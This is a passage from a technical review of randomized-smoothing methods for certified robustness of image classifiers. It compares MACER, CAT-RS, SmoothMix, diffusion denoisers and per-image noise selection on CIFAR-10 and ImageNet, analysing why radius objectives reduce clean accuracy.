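Other experiments at σ = 0.5, with all three changes in place, also suggest that the attack causes much of the loss in clean accuracy. Raising the number of attack steps from 2 to 10 lowers clean accuracy from 66.2% to 54.1% and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from 14.5% to 24.6%. Varying the threshold for discarding an image leaves clean accuracy between 59.2% and 60.0%. The timing has a somewhat larger effect than the threshold, as clean accuracy is 58.0% when training discards images at epoch 50 and 61.4% when it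 does so at epoch 130.

The attack might also lower accuracy because noise aimed at the network's mistakes is no longer Gaussian, and a network trained on the wrong kind of noise would do badly on both easy and hard images. With a step size of 2.0, eight times the default, clean accuracy drops to 38.1% and ACR to 0.533, both lower than with Gaussian training. At moderate strength, though, the attack increases accuracy at large radii, which a mismatch of noise alone would not do.

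Adding discarding to the other two changes raises clean accuracy from 75.0% to 76.6%, from 56.1% to 59.3% and from 39.7% to 42.0%, which is the result that simple neglect explains least well. Three runs of the full method with different random seeds varied by less than half a point, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason for it is that the number of training steps stays the same. With 58% of the images left, each appears about 1.7 times as often, including the borderline images just above the threshold, on which clean accuracy depends. A radius objective may therefore lower clean accuracy mainly by reducing training on images the network could still learn, while those it cannot learn matter little.

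### Smoothing already favours some classes

Gaussian training has no radius term, but it loses hard images too. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* reports the accuracy of the worst and best CIFAR-10 classes for networks trained with Gaussian noise (in %):

| σ | One noise draw: worst class | Best class | Ten noise draws: worst class | Best class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67 | 94 | 76 | 96 |
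| 0.25 | 55 | 90 | 68 | 92 |
| 0.5 | 46 | 84 | 51 | 84 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 73 | 28 | 74 |

At σ = 1.0, the smoothed classifier correctly classifies about a fifth of the cats and more than two thirds of the ships. Ten noise draws improve accuracy on the worst class at every noise level but don't remove the gap between classes.

The paper attributes the imbalance to the way smoothing shrinks class regions. Suppose the region a network assigns to a class is a ball of radius R in d dimensions. Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, so once that exceeds R, most noisy copies of even the centre fall outside the ball and are classified as something else. Training on noise enlarges compact classes and partly offsets this shrinkage, but at high noise levels it can enlarge some classes so much that they dominate the rest.

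According to the paper's calculations for pixel values from 0 to 1, any class confined to the region spanned by the training images loses all its certificates when σ is about 0.71 or higher. Networks trained with noise still certify many images at σ = 1.0, so their class regions must extend well beyond the range of real images.

Pal and Sulam also trace the effect of noise training to geometry, specifically to the interference distance, which is roughly the average distance between separate regions of the same class. If the regions are far apart, training on noise only shrinks them further and raises the error. Training on noise can help if the regions are close, because they then reinforce each other under noise. Their experiments suggest that real image data belong to the second case. Their analysis also predicts more errors at higher σ wherever the true label changes over short distances,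 which is one way an image can be hard.

Shrinkage explains why clean accuracy falls as σ rises, but this also happens with the Gaussian baseline. Shrinkage can explain the extra drop under MACER only if the radius term worsens the imbalance between classes. Class-by-class accuracies for MACER would show whether it does, but the paper doesn't report them.

### An unavoidable trade-off?

Robustness may require giving up some accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this trade-off exists in a simple setting. They argue that robust classifiers learn fundamentally different features from standard ones. Some features help on clean images but can be reversed by a small perturbation, so they are useful to a standard classifier but harmful to a robust one.

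Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, derive a limit on certified accuracy from Bayes error, the error that even the best possible classifier makes because the classes overlap. Requiring a constant label around each image in effect spreads the data out, which increases the overlap. For CIFAR-10 they calculate that certified accuracy can't exceed 67.49%, while the best method they cite reached 62.84% in 2023. The bound depends on the type and size of the perturbation, so it isn't comparable with the l2 results for smoothing. It limits certified accuracy at a chosen perturbation size, not clean accuracy.

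*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that a trade-off is inevitable. If images with different labels are more than 2r apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest image is correct on all of them and robust up to radius r. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) summarizes the earlier paper as finding that the classes in several image datasets are far enough apart for both accuracy and robustness at typical perturbation sizes. This shows that a suitable classifier exists for those images, but not that training can find one that also works on new images, or that smoothing can produce it.

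At σ = 1.0, CAT-RS does better than MACER at every measured radius, so a trade-off can't account for all of MACER's loss of accuracy.

### Surrogates with the wrong minimum

A surrogate can also fail because minimizing it doesn't minimize the error it replaces. In learning theory, a surrogate is consistent if any sequence of classifiers that drives the surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the true error to its minimum. Calibration is the same requirement at a single input, where the label is +1 with some probability and −1 otherwise. In ordinary two-class problems the two properties are equivalent, and cross-entropy has both. MACER's condition that a surrogate never be smaller than the true error is much weaker, because minimizing an upper bound can leave the error far from its minimum.

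The formal results for robust classification concern adversarial training, where the loss for an image is its worst value within a distance ε. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, prove that no convex margin loss is calibrated for this problem. Such a loss φ depends only on a score α, whose sign gives the label. When both labels are equally likely, the expected loss is

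½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ≥ φ(0)

so a score of 0 is optimal. Scores just above and just below 0 are then almost as good, and a classifier that mixes them is easy to attack.

Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, gives an example in which both classes are spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. The lowest possible error is 50%, which a classifier achieves by always returning the same label. Another classifier gives a score of −1/n at the centre and 1/n everywhere else. For any convex loss, its surrogate loss approaches the minimum as n grows. But every point lies within ε of the centre, so an attacker can always produce the wrong label, and the error is 100%.

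Meunier and colleagues propose losses that penalize scores near zero, such as the shifted sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(α − τ)). With τ = 1, a score of 0 has a loss of 0.73, while a large score of either sign has an average loss of 0.5 when both labels are equally likely. They prove that this loss is calibrated but leave open whether it is consistent. *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) originally stated that calibration was sufficient for consistency, but a later version corrects this. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) concludes that many commonly used surrogates have no guarantee. Frank now cites a full characterization, under which the shifted sigmoid is consistent for every data distribution.

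These failures probably matter little for images. Meunier and colleagues prove that if some classifier has zero error under attack, any margin loss calibrated for ordinary classification is also consistent under attack. Data with well-separated classes meet that condition. Frank also calls the counterexamples atypical. For data with a continuous density, a convex loss fails only if the attacker's best strategies always leave a region where both labels are equally likely.

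None of these theorems covers MACER, whose loss switches a term on and off, but a calculation suggests it has its own calibration problem. Suppose a group of images look alike under noise, with 70% labelled cat and 30% dog, and the network gives all of them the same probability p of being a cat. Cross-entropy alone is minimized at p = 0.7, so the classifier returns cat, the best available answer.

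If the network initially favours dog, however, MACER's radius term applies only to the dogs, because they are the only images the network classifies correctly. Just below p = 0.5, with β = 1 and λσ/2 = 1, cross-entropy pushes towards cat with a strength of 0.2, while the radius term pushes towards dog with 0.38. The network therefore keeps predicting dog, settles near p = 0.33 and mislabels 70% of the group instead of 30%. This can happen with any majority up to about 78%, and a larger β raises that limit.

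High noise makes more images look alike, so radius objectives should lose the most hard images at σ = 1.0. In that setting, MACER trains on CIFAR-10 without the radius term until the learning rate drops. This probably helps because cross-entropy then determines which side of the decision boundary each image falls on. The sweeps by Zhai and colleagues don't isolate this effect.

### Limited capacity

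If a network's capacity is limited, pushing harder on easy images leaves less capacity for the rest. Gao and colleagues show that training with noise reduces what a network can fit. They trained networks on randomly labelled data, which a network can learn only by memorizing it, and found that more noise brought training accuracy closer to test accuracy but considerably lowered accuracy on both clean and attacked images. They present this as a trade-off because less memorization also means less overfitting. Like shrinkage, this loss of capacity also affects the Gaussian baseline.

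If the capacity explanation holds for the radius term, the term should reduce clean accuracy more on smaller networks. Jeong and Shin's results at σ = 0.5 are consistent with this. MACER lost 4.0 points of clean accuracy on a 20-layer residual network and 1.5 on the 110-layer one. But these results cover only two networks, and the comparison may also reflect differences in training.

Limited network capacity also fits the ablation results better than simple neglect of hard images does. Adversarial noise makes easy images harder to fit and lowers clean accuracy, while discarding images the network can't learn frees capacity for the others. This could be tested directly by training MACER on networks of increasing width, with the same λ and schedule, and checking whether the gap to Gaussian training closes.

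## Ways to keep clean accuracy while enlarging the radius

Radius objectives reduce clean accuracy, and researchers have tried to recover it by changing the loss, adding data or a denoiser, and changing the noise. Denoisers have brought the largest gains, but they add a second, often much larger network.

### Delaying the radius term

MACER's remedy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 is to set λ to 12 only after the learning rate first drops. In the 2025 re-evaluation, MACER's clean accuracy is still 12 points below that of Gaussian training. Nobody appears to have published a run with λ = 12 from the start, so the benefit of the delay is unknown.

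On Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of small clothing images, Jeong and colleagues had to lower MACER's λ to 2 at σ = 1.0 to keep training stable. That gives the gap ξ a sixth of the weight it has on CIFAR-10 at the same noise level. MACER still lost 4.9 points of clean accuracy, so a small weight doesn't always prevent such a drop.

### CAT-RS and SmoothMix

CAT-RS leaves out the hardest noisy copies of a hard image because the network may be able to fit them only by memorizing the noise. For an easy image, it searches for harder noise because random noise rarely produces a mistake to learn from. For one CIFAR-10 image, a step works as follows:

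1. Draw k = 4 noisy copies and compute the share p̂ that the network classifies correctly.
2. Draw a number J from the binomial distribution with k trials and success probability p̂. If J is 0, use 1.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on each copy, add up the J smallest values and divide by k. This is L_low.
4. Around each noise vector, search within an l2 distance of 1.0 for the noise that moves the prediction furthest from a target ŷ, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The search takes four gradient steps and keeps the mean and standard deviation of the original noise. The largest divergence among the four copies is L_high.
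5. Update the weights to reduce L_low + λ · 1[J = k] · L_high.

The target ŷ is the set of vote shares from a separate network trained with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.25. If that network's votes on an image are split, CAT-RS doesn't push the prediction towards full confidence.

Suppose the network gives the correct label probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05 on the four copies, and classifies the first three correctly. Then p̂ is 0.75. There is a 42% chance that J is 3, in which case training ignores the fourth copy, which accounts for 89% of the total cross-entropy. There is a 32% chance that J is 4, and training then uses all four copies and adds L_high.

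Averaged over the noise draws, CAT-RS applies its L_high term about 75% of the time to an image whose correct label has a probability of 0.9, 17% of the time at 0.5 and 5% at 0.3. MACER's radius term, by contrast, applies in full once the soft smoothed classifier labels the image correctly. CAT-RS also avoids both the soft radius and Φ⁻¹.

Like SmoothAdv, SmoothMix attacks the image itself, but it then trains on blends of the original and attacked images. It also keeps the ordinary Gaussian loss on the original image, which SmoothAdv drops.

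Jeong and colleagues compared the methods at σ = 1.0. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy at the stated radius, in %:

| Method | ImageNet, r = 2.0 | MNIST, r = 2.5 | Fashion-MNIST, r = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 44 / 19 | 96.3 / 10.9 | 79.0 / 17.5 |
| MACER | not run | 91.6 / 20.0 | 74.1 / 27.4 |
| SmoothMix | 40 / 26 | 93.7 / 28.9 | 76.4 / 28.3 |
| CAT-RS | 44 / 27 | 93.2 / 30.0 | 73.8 / 31.7 |

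On ImageNet, CAT-RS certifies 8 percentage points more images than the baseline at radius 2.0, with no measured loss of clean accuracy. That comparison used 500 images and a baseline that probably used one noise draw. On Fashion-MNIST, CAT-RS loses slightly more clean accuracy than MACER, and on CIFAR-10 at this noise level its clean accuracy is 8.3 points below that of the four-draw baseline. SmoothMix keeps more clean accuracy than MACER on both small datasets and certifies more images at radius 2.5.

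SmoothMix's results depend on its settings. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, Jeong and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 45.1% and an ACR of 0.773, whereas the 2025 re-evaluation reports 42.4% and 0.788. Using more noise draws per image in CAT-RS similarly raises certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy, although extra draws improve clean accuracy in Gaussian training. Clean accuracy may fall in CAT-RS because L_high takes the worst case over more copies.

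### Pre-training and unlabelled images

Salman and colleagues gave SmoothAdv more data in two ways. In pre-training, they first trained the network with SmoothAdv on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. In self-training, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 500,000 extra images, and SmoothAdv trained on these as well as on the original data. The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in %:

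| Radius | SmoothAdv | With pre-training | With unlabelled images | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 85 / 73 | 90 / 80 | 90 / 80 | 91 / 81 |
| 0.75 | 75 / 48 | 74 / 52 | 80 / 52 | 72 / 52 |
| 1.5 | 53 / 29 | 54 / 30 | 52 / 29 | 51 / 29 |
| 2.0 | 44 / 18 | 41 / 19 | 42 / 19 | 41 / 18 |

Each cell uses the best network for that radius, so σ varies. In the top row, σ is probably 0.12, judging by the high clean accuracy. In the bottom row, it must be 1.0, because σ = 0.5 can't certify a radius of 2.0.

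At radius 0.25, extra data raises clean accuracy by 5 or 6 points and certified accuracy by 7 or 8. At radius 2.0, certified accuracy barely changes and clean accuracy falls by 2 or 3 points. Extra data therefore helps least at the noise level where radius objectives reduce clean accuracy the most. Salman and colleagues did not use the same data for Gaussian training, so the gain at small radii could be just as large without adversarial training.

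### Denoising before classification

The denoiser that Carlini and colleagues place before their classifier is a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to predict the noise in a noisy picture. For each noisy copy, their method works as follows:

1. Choose the diffusion step whose noise level matches σ.
2. Rescale the copy to the range the diffusion model expects at that step.
3. Run the diffusion model once, subtract the noise it predicts and undo the scaling.
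4. Classify the result.

A denoiser and the classifier that follows it together form one base classifier, so the usual certificate applies. The classifier can be one trained without noise, and training needs no surrogate for the radius.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tested this combination on CIFAR-10 with an 87-million-parameter vision transformer and a 50-million-parameter denoiser. The next table sets their figures beside those for Gaussian training and MACER from the 2025 re-evaluation (clean accuracy, then certified accuracy at the stated radius, in %):

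| σ and radius | Gaussian training | MACER | Denoiser and ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25, r = 0.75 | 81.3 / 32.4 | 78.7 / 40.8 | 86.6 / 35.3 |
| σ = 0.5, r = 1.0 | 68.7 / 23.7 | 64.7 / 34.0 | 73.5 / 28.6 |
| σ = 1.0, r = 2.0 | 51.5 / 6.0 | 39.5 / 18.6 | 48.0 / 4.9 |

The denoiser raises clean accuracy by about 5 points over Gaussian training at the two lower noise levels, even though its classifier was never trained on noise. But MACER certifies more images at the larger radii, and at σ = 1.0 the denoiser is worse than Gaussian training on both clean and certified accuracy. The denoised results use 10,000 noise samples for certification instead of 100,000, which lowers the largest certifiable radius from 3.8σ to 3.2σ but explains little of the gap.

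Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace the weakness to errors in the predicted noise. Substituting the prediction into the denoising formula gives

denoised image ≈ original image + σ · (true noise − predicted noise)

where the noise is in units of σ. The same prediction error therefore does more damage at higher σ, and the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on. Carlini and colleagues fine-tune the classifier on denoised images with ordinary cross-entropy. Hedayatnia and colleagues first change the noise by one small gradient step that increases the classifier's loss, then denoise and train on the result.

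The experiments used a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, as in MACER, and an 87-million-parameter transformer on ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in %. The noise levels are inferred from the radii and clean accuracies.

| Method | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5, r = 1.0 | ImageNet, σ = 0.5, r = 1.0 | ImageNet, σ = 1.0, r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACER, published figures | 66.0 / 38.0 | not included | not included |
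| Denoiser, ordinary classifier | 62.0 / 23.0 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 30 |
| Denoiser, fine-tuned classifier | 72.8 / 42.8 | 76 / 59 | 67 / 39 |
| Denoiser, adversarial noise | 75.2 / 46.6 | 79 / 64 | 68 / 40 |

Fine-tuning with plain cross-entropy accounts for most of the improvement on CIFAR-10. It raises clean accuracy by almost 11 points and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 by almost 20, bringing both above MACER's. The further gain from adversarial noise is less certain because the CIFAR-10 figures come from 500 test images. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 images, so each has a standard error of 4 to 5 points.

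The ImageNet results at σ = 0.5 are still among the strongest from 2025 and 2026. Clean accuracy is 79%, compared with 57% for Gaussian training with a 50-layer network, but much of that difference may come from the larger classifier and the 552-million-parameter denoiser. A fair test of the radius surrogate would compare results with and without it, using the same classifier and denoiser.

In Hedayatnia and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, only SmoothAdv beats their denoising method, with 80.1% clean and 63.4% certified accuracy against 75.2% and 62.8%. The SmoothAdv figures appear to come from the version trained on 500,000 extra images. On MNIST at radius 1.25, their best network has lower clean accuracy than the figure they quote for MACER (95.4% against 99.0%) but higher certified accuracy (92.0% against 83.0%).

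In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) run many denoising steps and adapt them to the input. They treat the steps as a sequence of noisy measurements of the image and use tools from differential privacy to certify the whole sequence. They report higher clean and certified accuracy on ImageNet.

### Predicting σ for each image

A single noise level σ is a compromise, because the σ that gives the largest certified radius varies widely between images. Sun, Mao and Vechev therefore train a second network to predict σ from the image. Their certificate is valid only if the predicted σ is constant throughout the certified ball, because a perturbed image with a different σ would be evaluated by a different smoothed classifier, which the certificate doesn't cover.

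To guarantee that σ stays constant, they smooth the second network too. Certification has three steps:

1. Add noise at a fixed level to the image, let the second network vote on σ, and certify a radius R_σ within which the winning σ can't change.
2. Smooth the classifier with that σ and certify a radius R_c for the label in the usual way.
3. Return the label with the smaller of the two radii.

If the label is certified up to a radius of 0.9 but the choice of σ only up to 0.6, the overall certified radius is 0.6. The error probabilities of the two certificates add up, so each is allowed half of the usual 0.001. With 10,000 samples, this lowers the largest radius that can be certified only from 3.20σ to 3.17σ.

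The second network is trained with target probabilities exp(R_i)/Σ exp(R_j), where R_i is the training image's estimated certified radius at candidate noise level i. An image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels gets targets of 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, so a wrong choice carries a high loss. With radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the targets are nearly equal. The method also uses consistency regularization to enlarge R_σ.

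The table compares fixed and predicted noise levels on CIFAR-10, using the same denoiser and ordinary classifier throughout (accuracies in %):

| Noise level | Clean | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| Predicted σ | 68.3 | 41.3 | 19.9 | 7.6 | 3.5 |

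Compared with a fixed σ of 1.0, predicting σ raises clean accuracy by 20 points but lowers certified accuracy at radius 2.0 by 1.4 points. A fixed σ of 0.5 gives higher certified accuracy than predicting σ at every radius up to 1.5, so the method is useful mainly when one classifier has to cover both very small and very large radii. Fine-tuning the classifier at the predicted noise levels raises clean accuracy to 70.5% and certified accuracy at radius 2.0 to 6.7%.

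The case for predicting σ is stronger on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, the method has a clean accuracy of 74.0% and certifies 17.0% of images at radius 2.0. An ordinary classifier behind the same denoiser has a clean accuracy of 74.4% at σ = 0.5 but certifies 0% of images at that radius. At σ = 1.0, its clean accuracy is 56.0% and it certifies 24.0%.

Multiscale, a 2024 method by Jeong and Shin, tries several noise levels and uses the largest one that yields a certificate. On ImageNet it does better than predicted σ in clean accuracy (75.0%) and in certified accuracy at radius 2.0 (25.2%), but at radius 1.0 it certifies 41.0% of images, against 48.0% with predicted σ. On CIFAR-10 its clean accuracy is 76.5%, 6 points higher than the fine-tuned predicted-σ classifier's.

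### Mixing noise levels

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Mixture-of-Gaussians Randomized Smoothing*, Rostermundt and Anderson smooth each image with several noise levels at once. They prove this is equivalent to applying ordinary smoothing several times in sequence, and certify a radius using the largest noise level, σ. On CIFAR-10, they report clean accuracy close to that of the largest σ alone and much higher certified accuracy at intermediate radii.

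The proof defines the combined noise as the sum of independent Gaussian draws, which is a single, wider Gaussian. It therefore doesn't cover a true mixture, in which each noisy copy uses one of the noise levels. But the experiments seem to use a true mixture. One of them has ten levels spaced evenly from 0.25 to 0.5, which would add up to a σ of about 1.2, and clean accuracy would then probably fall far below its level at σ = 0.5.

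For a true mixture, the formula can give too large a certified radius. Suppose an image lies 0.25 from a linear classifier's decision boundary, and half of its noisy copies use σ = 0.25 and half use σ = 0.5. The classifier correctly labels 84% of the first half and 69% of the second, or 77% overall. The formula then gives a radius of 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.77), or about 0.36, but a perturbation just over 0.25 changes the label. The reported gains at intermediate radii are therefore not reliable evidence of certified robustness.

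### Combinations with a MACER-style loss

Of these remedies, only the λ schedule appears to have been used with MACER's loss, apparently without a control run. Salman and colleagues tested extra data with SmoothAdv. CAT-RS and SmoothMix replace the radius term, and Hedayatnia and colleagues use MACER only for comparison.

In one experiment, Sun, Mao and Vechev used the predicted σ to choose between a fine-tuned denoised classifier for σ = 0.25 and a classifier for σ = 1.0 that was trained for large radii in the 2025 re-evaluation. This pair gave a better trade-off than using the same ordinary denoised classifier at both noise levels. A MACER network could replace the σ = 1.0 classifier, so that its low clean accuracy would affect only the images sent to it.

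Another untested option is to use MACER's radius term to fine-tune the classifier that follows a denoiser. The results with plain cross-entropy suggest that this network would start from a much higher clean accuracy, but each training step would have to run the denoiser on every noisy copy.

### Faster certification

Some 2026 work uses a surrogate to avoid the thousands of noisy copies of each image that certification needs. *RRISE* fits a copy of a trained classifier to predict the smoothed classifier's vote shares from the clean image. The copy learns from vote counts collected in advance. Because the original classifier doesn't change, this surrogate can't enlarge the true certified radius or restore lost clean accuracy.

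A calibration step turns the prediction into a radius. It uses held-out images to find a margin δ such that the predicted top-class probability q minus δ is usually below the true p_A. The certified radius is then σΦ⁻¹(q − δ). With q = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, for example, the radius is 1.04σ instead of 1.28σ. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of that obtained by sampling, and after about 100,000 images the method has saved as much computation as its training required. The method's error probability is an average over images drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, whereas the sampling guarantee holds for each image separately.

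*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* instead approximates the effect of noise with a linear expansion of the network around the clean image. It reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices and doesn't require training with noise, which would avoid one source of lost clean accuracy. But its confidence interval accounts only for the error from sampling the approximation. If the linear expansion is inaccurate, the certified radius may not hold for the actual smoothed classifier.
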